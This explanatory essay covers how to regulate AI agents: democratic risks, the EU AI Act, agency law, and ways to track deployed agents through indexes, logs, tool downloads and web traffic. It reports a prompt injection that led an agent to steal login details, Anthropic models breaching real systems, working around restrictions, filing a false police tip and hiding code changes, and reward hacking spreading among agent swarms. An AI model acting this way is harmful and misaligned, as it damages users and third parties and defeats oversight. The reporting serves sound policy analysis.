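# Governing AI agents as agents: tracking AI companions and financial agents and their risks to democracy

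## What AI agents are and how they entered the debate about democracy

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, observing what each action changes and adjusting the next one. The agents that companies now sell run on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People use them to write and test computer programs, to research a question across many websites and, less often, to shop or book travel. An agent can act on a mistake, for example by sending an email or making a payment, before anyone reviews it, whereas a chatbot's user still decides whether to follow its bad advice.

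That difference has drawn the attention of people who study democracy. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2025) argued that democracies need rules made for agents, and that researchers should first find out which agents exist and what they do. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University. Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.

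Computer scientists were studying agents long before language models existed. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, in the summer of 2025, draws on a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in which an agent acts by itself, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its surroundings and works towards specific goals. A thermostat barely qualifies, since it senses a temperature and flips a switch. A self-driving car qualifies much more fully because it has to see, plan a route and cope with unforeseen situations. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, which makes it difficult to define in law.

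### From language model to agent

A language model by itself is not an agent. It takes in text, images or sound and produces text, keeps no memory between exchanges, and cannot start a task on its own. Developers turn it into a *language model agent* ("agent" for short) by adding *scaffolding*, the software that lets it take in information, act, remember and plan. Lazar and Cuéllar divide scaffolding into perceptual, action and cognitive parts.

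Suppose Ana photographs a handwritten shopping list and asks an agent to have everything delivered by six o'clock for no more than $80. Ana is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The company that offers her the agent is its *provider*. Perceptual scaffolding passes her photograph, her message and a description of the available tools to the model. The model plans to read the list, search the shop for each item, check the total and pay. Cognitive scaffolding stores this plan and fetches from long-term memory a note that someone in the household has a nut allergy.

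The model then produces a line of text in a fixed format, requesting a search of the shop's catalogue for oat milk. The text has no effect until the action scaffolding recognises it as a command and runs it on the shop's system. The perceptual scaffolding returns the result to the model, which shows that the usual brand is out of stock and two others are available. The model picks the one without nuts, adds it to the basket with another command and goes on to the next item. After twenty or thirty rounds, the basket costs $86. A verifier, a piece of cognitive scaffolding that checks each proposed step against a set of rules, stops the payment. The model removes an expensive cheese, which brings the total down to $78. The action scaffolding then charges Ana's card, and she gets a message with the delivery time.

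The model made nearly every choice in this sequence, but it affected the world only through the scaffolding. Without the payment tool, the same model could only recommend a brand of oat milk. It could do much more if it had Ana's bank login and a vague instruction.

Lazar and Cuéllar count a system as a language model agent only if the language model helps to plan and choose actions. They exclude Cicero, a Meta program that played the board game Diplomacy, because it used its language model only to exchange messages with other players. According to Lazar and Cuéllar, developers once hoped to build agents mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over vast numbers of simulated attempts. Such agents often failed when the real setting differed from the simulation. Developers still use reinforcement learning heavily, but language models took over planning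 and choosing actions because they have enough general competence to handle situations that nobody simulated.

Agents that run errands like Ana's are on the market, but hardly anyone shops with them. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots both launched in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* that AI agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million total rides and deliveries. Part of the reason is that an agent can save very little time when ordering a car, which Uber's chief executive said takes a median of 50 seconds.

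How much an agent can do unsupervised is separate from how skilled it is. *Task-autonomy* is the ability to complete a task without human instruction or oversight, and Ana's agent had it. *Role-autonomy* is the ability to do what a worker in a job does, which includes choosing the tasks. An agent with role-autonomy might notice that the fridge was emptying and decide, without being asked, to delay shopping until the rent was paid. There is no sharp line between the two. Some human jobs involve little choice of tasks, so an agent without role-autonomy can still replace the people who do them.

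Lazar and Cuéllar built their argument around agents with competent to expert skill in a wide range of tasks, a lot of task-autonomy and little role-autonomy. In September 2025 this was an assumption about the near future, but it now roughly describes the agents that exist. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. By November 2026 the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Whole jobs are still harder for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard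 for an employee.

### A method that avoids forecasts

People have long made poor predictions about how computers would affect democracy. In 1984 the political theorist Langdon Winner was already making fun of "computer romantics" who expected each new machine to finally deliver the democratic promise of computing. Pessimists have been little more accurate. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar 2025), an essay on method published a few months before the joint paper, reviews several of their failed predictions. Personalised media did not seal everyone into a filter bubble, microtargeted advertising turned out to have modest effects, if any, and the flood of synthetic content that some writers expected to bring down democratic institutions has not done so.

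By the summer of 2025, the same argument had extended to agents. At the Oxford symposium, participants worried that agents that fetch people's news could personalise it to an extreme or be used for targeted manipulation, while some hoped that agents could moderate public deliberation. Simon and colleagues add that the evidence on actual effects is limited and mixed.

Lazar and Cuéllar try to avoid repeating these mistakes by claiming less. Their method, *anticipatory ethics*, asks which features of a technology make particular harms or benefits more or less likely in the society that will receive it. It does not add up those harms and benefits to predict the overall outcome. The analyst starts from a plausible extension of existing systems, holds political and economic institutions roughly as they are, and works out what one feature of the technology would encourage. Lazar calls the range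 of futures this method can reach the "technological horizon".

One of his own examples starts from the premise that agents greatly extend what their principals can do. Large platform companies dominate the economy that agents will enter and already hold considerable power over their users, so we should expect agents to push towards further concentration of power. Competition or regulation could outweigh this tendency.

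Critics of anticipatory ethics complain that it lends credibility to the industry's marketing and distracts from harms happening now. Lazar replies that a conditional claim ("if agents become this capable, expect this pressure") does not advertise anything, and that nobody has shown that attention to future risks comes at the expense of present ones. The first reply is stronger than the second, which only shifts the burden of proof. His best evidence that the method works is the case of discriminatory algorithms. Researchers warned early that machine-learning systems would make biased decisions about people, and the harm since then has been smaller than readers of their papers might have feared. Lazar credits the warnings. He may well be right, but when a predicted harm does not occur, the method offers no way to tell whether the warning worked or was mistaken.

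He thinks anticipation is most worthwhile when four conditions hold: the technology is advancing quickly, discoveries soon come into wide use, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. He concedes that the second condition is contentious for AI, because computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technologies usually take a long time to spread from the laboratory into products. The figure of four Uber rides in a week supports their argument, at least for errands.

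Lazar and Cuéllar do not always keep to their own restraint about forecasting. They write, for example, that agents will "almost certainly" speed up the growth of corporate power over digital life. Such passages are safer to read as hypotheses. A list of hazards also does not show how large they are, and finding that out requires studying the agents people actually use.

### What counts as harm to democracy

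Lazar and Cuéllar reject as too narrow the view that agents harm democracy only if they help turn a democracy into something else. Some political scientists, including Adam Przeworski, hold that a country with competitive elections and peaceful transfers of power is in good democratic health, whatever else its citizens quarrel about. Lazar and Cuéllar also choose not to focus on elections. So many things influence a national vote that isolating the effect of one is extremely hard, and changing people's votes is difficult in any case. A tool that gives one side an advantage this year will also be in the other side's hands by the next. Existing institutions are a poor standard for judging harm too, because many of them do a bad job of serving the values that justify them.

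They therefore measure harm against two values. One is the relationship between citizens and public decisions, which needs both participation and delegation. People who take part in public life learn from it, show others their commitment, and run less risk that intermediaries will water down what they want. They also have to delegate much of the work to representatives and officials, since modern government depends on expertise and a division of labour. The other value is democratic freedom, which includes the liberties of thought, speech, association and assembly, the right to vote and to stand for office, and a people's collective ability to govern itself. If foreign banks dictated an elected government's budget, the country's citizens would have less democratic freedom than their constitution promised, even if its elections were fair.

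Among these freedoms, *cognitive autonomy* matters most for AI companions. It is the capacity to form beliefs and make choices that one would endorse on good reflection, free of covert manipulation. It goes further than freedom of thought, which protects people from punishment for their beliefs, because it also requires that those beliefs be their own. People still form their views in conversation, and a friend who argues openly for a party does not violate their cognitive autonomy. A companion designed to steer its user towards extreme views would.

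Lazar and Cuéllar's definition identifies a real harm, but its breadth makes that harm hard to detect, and they leave that problem to others. Researchers can count votes and survey opinions before and after a conversation, but they can't directly observe whether a person would endorse a new belief under better conditions. Asking the person is not always reliable, because someone won over by a skilled manipulator may sincerely endorse the result. Lazar and Cuéllar also admit that the line between cognitive autonomy and stubbornness can be subtle.

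### Three requests and two early signs

The first recommendation of Lazar and Cuéllar is to repair democratic institutions, which were weakening before agents arrived: by their figures 2.3 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion in 2016. Their second is *agent-specific governance*, meaning laws, standards and norms whose object is the agent with its tools and permissions, and not only the underlying model or the sector of use. Under that heading they make three requests:

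1. Track which agents companies are building and how people use them.
2. Map the risks of those agents to democratic values.
3. Work out legal and wider normative regimes suited to agents, including principles for which decisions people may hand over to a machine.

They chose this order because they want to understand the agents better before anyone prescribes rules. They make exceptions for stronger safeguards against surveillance and strict transparency duties on companies that provide AI companions, and would legislate both immediately.

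They propose tracking two *leading indicators*, measurable signs that change before the harm occurs. One is the *agentic companion*, an AI system that keeps up a personal relationship with a user and can remember, start contact or act. The other is the *financial agent*, which can pay, borrow, trade or move money for its principal.

They argue that AI companions are worth watching because influence works best through a relationship, and companions make relationships easy to create. They also cite early research in which users grew strongly attached to their companions. Such attachment can exist for years before anyone tries to exploit it for political ends, so researchers could detect the opportunity for manipulation before any manipulation occurs.

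Lazar and Cuéllar say very little about financial agents, which they name in a single phrase. They add that agents are faster and more tireless than people and coordinate on a scale people cannot match, so careless use of them in financial markets, for instance, could destabilise whole systems. They do not explain how trouble in the markets would affect participation, delegation or democratic freedom. One possible link is in an earlier part of the paper, where they attribute the electoral success of illiberal leaders since the 2008 financial crisis partly to economic malaise and rising inequality. On that reasoning, a crash that agents caused or deepened would have political effects as well as financial ones. Lazar and Cuéllar do not make this connection, and until someone does so with evidence, the case for treating financial agents as a warning sign for democracy is much weaker than the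 case for companions.

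## Why rules might be written for agents rather than for models or uses

Most AI law regulates either models, for example by requiring safety tests for the most capable ones, or uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Lazar and Cuéllar propose also regulating the agent itself, including its tools and permissions. Such rules are worth adding only if agents can cause harm that rules for models and uses don't address.

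### One model, with and without a bank login

Suppose Ana has $12,000 in savings and asks a language model where she could earn more interest. In a chat window, the model can only recommend an account. It may fail to mention that the account would lock her money up for five years, but Ana will probably notice when she reads the bank's terms.

If a provider builds the same model into an agent and Ana gives it her bank login, the same oversight leads to a $12,000 transfer that she can't reverse before the rent is due. The agent also reads web pages to compare rates, and a criminal may have planted text on one of them to trick it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which instructions hidden on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its user's login details and code. In a chat window without tools, hidden text could at most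 distort an answer.

Permissions can also reduce the danger. If the bank issues the agent a separate login that can move no more than $200 a day, a thief who tricks the agent can take at most $200 before Ana checks her account the next morning. The model is the same in all three cases, so a safety test of the model would not tell them apart. Neither would a rule about uses, because Ana is looking after her savings each time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws the same contrast between an AI adviser that recommends trades and one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars.

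The harm an agent can do depends as much on its surroundings as on its tools. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a sealed environment the same behaviour would have harmed nobody. The model also mattered. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, its Claude Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Rules on tools and surroundings would therefore have to supplement rules on models, not replace them.

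### How the EU's AI Act fits agents

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both models and uses but has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to agents but argue that its duties fit them badly.

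The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether its provider intends it as a safety component of a regulated product or for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. Moving a customer's savings is not on the list. An all-purpose agent has no single intended purpose, so it was unclear whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing its product in general terms. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would close much of this gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes the listed uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough. Oddly, Ana's agent might then be high-risk because someone could use it to screen job applicants, but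 not because it can empty her account.

The high-risk duties can also be hard to apply to agents. Providers must declare how accurate their system is. Testers can measure the accuracy of image-recognition software by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance, people disagree about what the correct answer is. Providers must also include a "stop" button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. If Ana presses the button after her agent has closed one account and before it has opened the next, there may be no safe state to return to.

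The Act places only light duties on the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, although the deployer often decides which tools and permissions an agent gets. Providers of high-risk systems must design human oversight measures, but as Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, deployers do not have to implement them. Companies that make the tools an agent calls on, such as a payment service, are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, and it reaches them mainly through contracts. After an accident, each company may hold a different piece of the evidence.

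The Act's rules for the most capable models work better, and they seem to take some account of how agents operate. A voluntary code of practice, which 24 model providers had signed by mid-2026, calls for companies to test those models with tools and scaffolding attached. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these model rules the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents, though they doubt that the code would help much with an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies over a long task.

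Much of their criticism concerns duties that no company yet has to meet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply to the eight listed areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An amending law postponed both dates, partly because the necessary technical standards were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The ban on harmful manipulation already applies. Since 2 August 2026, interactive systems have also had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

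The case that the Act fits agents badly rests on a reading of its text, and regulators may resolve some of the difficulties through interpretation. Monitoring released agents will be harder. Gardhouse and colleagues think this monitoring is necessary because many of the risks appear only after release. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

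### What goes wrong when people delegate

Before co-writing *Regulating AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt approached the subject through the much older problem of what can go wrong when one person acts for another. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on economics and on the common law of agency, the rules for lawyers, brokers and others who act on someone's behalf. Kolt uses this law only as an analogy. The standard American summary of it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and most scholars seem to agree.

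Kolt's diagnosis begins with *information asymmetry*, where the agent has information the principal lacks. An employer can't fully judge a candidate before hiring, or check every piece of work afterwards. Ana's agent may have compared forty savings accounts, but she sees only one recommendation. A human agent has a legal duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want. That duty is hard to apply to a language model because researchers are still working out how to determine what a model "knows" and whether it reports this accurately.

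The next difficulty is *discretionary authority*. No instruction covers everything, so an agent has to fill the gaps. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open what the agent may sell, to whom, and by what methods. By law, a human agent should interpret such an instruction reasonably, and sometimes check with the person who gave it. If Ana tells her agent to find a better home for her savings, it is unclear whether she has authorised it to open an account in her name.

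Finally, the law requires *loyalty* of human agents, who may not profit from the principal's transactions or help the other side. When Kolt wrote, there was only limited evidence that AI agents pursued interests of their own, and he worried at least as much about the companies behind them. Ana's provider, for example, might take a commission from one of the banks. The evidence about the agents themselves has since grown. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic described models that acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. Their methods included altering records and hiding a code change. The company also reported substantial progress on an older problem, models resorting to blackmail in tests.

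People usually control human agents by rewarding, monitoring and punishing them. Kolt argues that all three may work less well on AI agents. A commission motivates a broker who wants money, but it might not change how a program does its task. Supervisors may be unable to follow an agent that works very fast and takes steps no person would expect. It is also unclear how fining software or damaging its reputation could change its behaviour.

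AI agents are easier to control than people in one respect, though, because everything an agent does passes through its scaffolding, which can record or block each action, as the verifier did when Ana's basket came to $86. No employer can install such a check between a worker's decision and action. Fines can also still deter the companies that build and sell agents. Kolt's diagnosis is therefore best read as a reason to build limits into the software and hold the people behind it liable, which is consistent with his own conclusion that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure.

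### Failures that appear only in action or in groups

In 2025 Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small vending machine in its office. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better there, but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A filter for dangerous outputs would not have flagged any single discount. The losses built up over weeks of dealing with customers who had learned that Claude would give in.

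Anthropic disclosed more worrying behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

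Anthropic, judging its own product, rated the overall impact as minimal. But it responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limited what the agents could reach. Asking the model questions in a chat window could not have revealed this behaviour, because there would have been no restriction to work around and no website to act on.

Other failures arise only when several agents interact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without really doing it, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. Among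 agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments don't measure how often cheating spreads among deployed agents. They do show that a model can pass a test on its own and fail in a team, so a certificate for the model would have been misleading. A supervisor who caught and rejected the first cheat would not have solved the problem either. Much simpler software has already produced a similar result in an ordinary market. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where pricing programs that adapted to one another learned to raise margins at drivers' expense.

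### Whether existing law is enough

Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. If an agent misdirects Ana's savings, existing rules on payments, contracts and negligence already settle many questions about who bears the loss. Technology-neutral law stays useful because judges can apply it to products its drafters never imagined. Sector regulators also have relevant expertise, so a banking supervisor will understand a payment failure better than a new AI office would. Britain's financial regulator has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI.

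European officials take a similar position. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had described agents as covered "mainly" by the rules for general-purpose AI systems. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Even Gardhouse and colleagues want lawmakers to turn to contract, tort and financial law.

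However, general law mostly works after the harm, and it depends on evidence. To recover her money, Ana may have to show whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the agent's provider, the maker of a payment tool or her own vague instruction. She can hardly do that without a record of what the agent did and what she had allowed it to do, and contract and negligence law don't require anyone to keep one. Sector rules have a further weakness, because one agent can shop, move money and book a doctor's appointment within an hour, under three different regulators. These problems support adding a few agent-specific rules, on matters such as records and permissions, to help ordinary law work, but they do little to support a separate code covering everything agents do.

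### Where an agent begins

A law for agents also has to identify them, and the Commission calls the line between agents and other AI blurry. A chatbot that searches the web acts a little, while an older office program that pays invoices automatically acts more, even though it contains no AI. Wherever lawmakers draw the line, the law will cover some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones, and companies will have a reason to design products that fall just outside it.

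Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid a single line by grading systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction. They adapted the scale from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 2 the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take over, and at level 5 nobody oversees the system.
- *Efficacy* combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people.
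- *Goal complexity* runs from one goal that the system can pursue directly to many subgoals that it has to balance against one another. At the top it generates goals of its own.
- *Generality* runs from a single task, such as one board game, to everything the human mind can do.

The four scores make up an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worked out profiles for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, for two language models and for Waymo's self-driving car:

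| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but can affect only a game, so its autonomy is no cause for alarm. Duties could depend on a system's scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for systems with little autonomy, and continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, for those with a lot. A profile describes a system as deployed, so Ana's model would get a new profile when she gave it her bank login.

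Her case also shows a gap in the efficacy scale, which distinguishes simulated surroundings, physical ones, and "mediated" ones in which the system affects the world only through people. A bank transfer needs no human go-between and moves no physical object, so it fits none of these, even though it may be irreversible. Grading financial agents would require another category. The scores also rest on the judgement of two researchers, who call for measurable indices, and lawmakers would still have to decide at which score a duty begins. But if duties increase in several small steps, misplacing one step does less damage than misplacing a single line between agents and everything else.

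### Acting too early

Rules written now could also preserve today's designs. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before anyone sold language model agents. Had legislators added detailed rules for agents in early 2025, they would probably have had in mind products like OpenAI's Operator, which typed and clicked in a web browser. Compliance costs also weigh more on a start-up than on a company with a large legal department, and big companies help to write the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues note complaints that several leading American developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Agent rules drafted in the same way could strengthen the companies whose power worries Lazar and Cuéllar.

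Lawmakers can reduce the first danger by prescribing results. For example, a rule that Ana must be able to withdraw an agent's access to her bank account at any time would make sense for almost any design. They can reduce the second by tying duties to what an agent is able to do, so that a start-up with a harmless product has few duties. California and New York have instead aimed their laws at large developers. That spares small firms, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it may miss very capable agents from smaller companies. Nobody has yet measured how agent-specific rules affect design or competition, which is a good reason to study agents before regulating them in detail, as Lazar and Cuéllar propose.

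In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a general case for patience, based on the slow spread of new technologies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society. On this view, regulators will have time to see problems coming, and should make society more resilient and be wary of drastic measures against speculative dangers. Companies also have reason to keep control of their agents, since a business gains nothing from an agent it can't rely on.

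Agents may need rules of their own even if AI is a normal technology. Cars are a normal technology, and they have number plates, brake tests and speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, and a legal limit on what an agent may do with a bank account would apply the same idea. Their argument is stronger against rushing to make rules than against having them. It is less reassuring about the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, which happened in tests and inside the company, where agents can reach real websites long before most people have any use for them.

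## How researchers find out which agents are deployed

Nobody has a complete list of the AI agents in use, because a bank can build one for its own staff or a hobbyist can run one at home without announcing it. Researchers therefore rely on sources such as product documentation, providers' logs, tool downloads, web traffic and accident reports. Estimates can differ widely depending on the source. Computing work makes up about 30% of what people do with agents by one measure and 92% by another.

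### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed survey of 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Kolt is one of its senior authors. The researchers asked several language models to search for candidates, which produced 95 names. They then checked the list against other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products.

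To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, with at least three tool calls in a row and no step-by-step instructions. It had to be able to change things as well as read them. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and general-purpose. Twelve of the 30 agents are chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, five mainly operate a browser or a device, and thirteen are platforms for automating business tasks.

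The general-purpose rule excludes companion apps and trading bots, and neither appears even among the 95 candidates. Some of the 30 agents can spend money, such as ChatGPT Agent, which asks for the user's approval at checkout. But the Index has no field for whether an agent can make payments, so readers can't use it to identify the financial agents. It is slightly more useful on companions, because the annotators looked at whether a product's design encourages people to treat it as human.

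Each agent has 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company behind it, technical capabilities, autonomy and user control, interaction with other systems, and safety. Seven researchers filled in the 1,350 entries from public documents, without testing the agents, and a second person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports a response rate of 23%, with substantive comments from only 4 of 30.

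Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Nine of the 30 had published scores on capability tests. The Index measures disclosure, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The company may have kept the results private.

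People outside the company and its customers learn even less. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Businesses that build agents on someone else's platform usually must decide for themselves whether to disclose it.

Nearly all the products, apart from those made by Chinese developers, rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A fault in one of these model families could therefore affect many products at once.

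The AI Agent Index goes out of date quickly. Its website still presents the 2025 edition, and no newer one seems to have appeared. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots came out too late to be included.

### What providers can see in their logs

A provider's logs show what people do with an agent, which documentation doesn't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of logs. The first came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the researchers could follow a piece of work from start to finish. The second came from the API, the connection through which other businesses build Claude into their products. It covered requests from thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't reliably link the requests that belonged to one task.

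Suppose Ana's shopping agent runs on Claude. Anthropic might see a request to search for oat milk and another to pay $78 but be unable to tell that they came from the same errand. It also would not know whether the shop had asked Ana to confirm the order.

The median stretch of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though that threshold fell somewhat afterwards.

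The logs also show how people's supervision changes as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but its researchers acknowledge that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

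The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude classify them. Nearly half concerned software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

These percentages are uncertain. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's judgement. Where they could check it, Claude sometimes detected human involvement that wasn't there. Claude rated one group of requests, from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. The method also leaves out activities that only a few customers carry out, so it could miss a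 rare and dangerous use.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings. It cites them when it advises lawmakers not to require human approval for every action, a requirement that would make its products slower to use. The advice may be right, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis. A later Anthropic study had a large sample, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people up to April 2026, but it also covered only the company's own product.

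### Counting the tools that agents can call

Outsiders can count the tools made for agents because many developers publish them for anyone to use. The dominant standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that connects to a service such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet. Any compatible agent can then use the tools on that server.

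For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK government's AI Security Institute searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers. He found 73,338 possible servers, of which 19,388 remained after he removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars and entries that were not MCP servers. The remaining servers offered 177,436 tools, which a language model sorted into those that read information, those that help an agent reason and those that act. As a check, fourteen people with degrees in machine learning labelled 100 tools each, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

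Stein estimated use from download figures, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *How are AI Agents used?*, describes it as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

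Tool counts can give early warning of features that AI companies later add to their own products. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT.

Download counts are much weaker evidence of what agents then do. Someone may download a tool and never use it. The counts also miss the private tools that companies write and the services that many people connect inside a chatbot without downloading anything. Downloads show only which server someone installed, so Stein had to assume that every installation meant one use of each tool on it. If a server has nine tools for acting and one for reading, and an agent only reads, the method still records nine uses of tools for acting. A few servers also dominate the data. On one of the two download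 sites, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying even one of them could distort the trend.

Downloads also don't show what an agent does with a general-purpose tool, such as whether it uses a browser tool to read the news or to buy shares. Such tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents begin to write their own tools as needed. AI already helps to write many of the public tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months.

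Stein also compared his results with earlier studies, and the share of agent use that belongs to computing and mathematical jobs varied widely. It was 30% of requests to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, and 52% of use on Anthropic's API. It was 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and 92% of tool downloads. These figures differ partly because requests, pieces of text and downloads are not comparable units. The users also differ, since installing an MCP server takes more technical skill than typing a question into a browser. The researchers' choice of data may therefore partly explain the common claim that people use agents mainly for coding.

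### Looking for agents in web traffic

Agents that use websites also leave records on them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, can add up these records across many sites. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare classed 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 as automated. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's blog, announced that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold.

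That label is wrong because the figure covers every kind of bot. An engineer points out in IBM's *The web's top user?* that programs have produced a lot of traffic for years by copying web pages or indexing them for search engines. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling bots, so it has a reason to stress how many there are.

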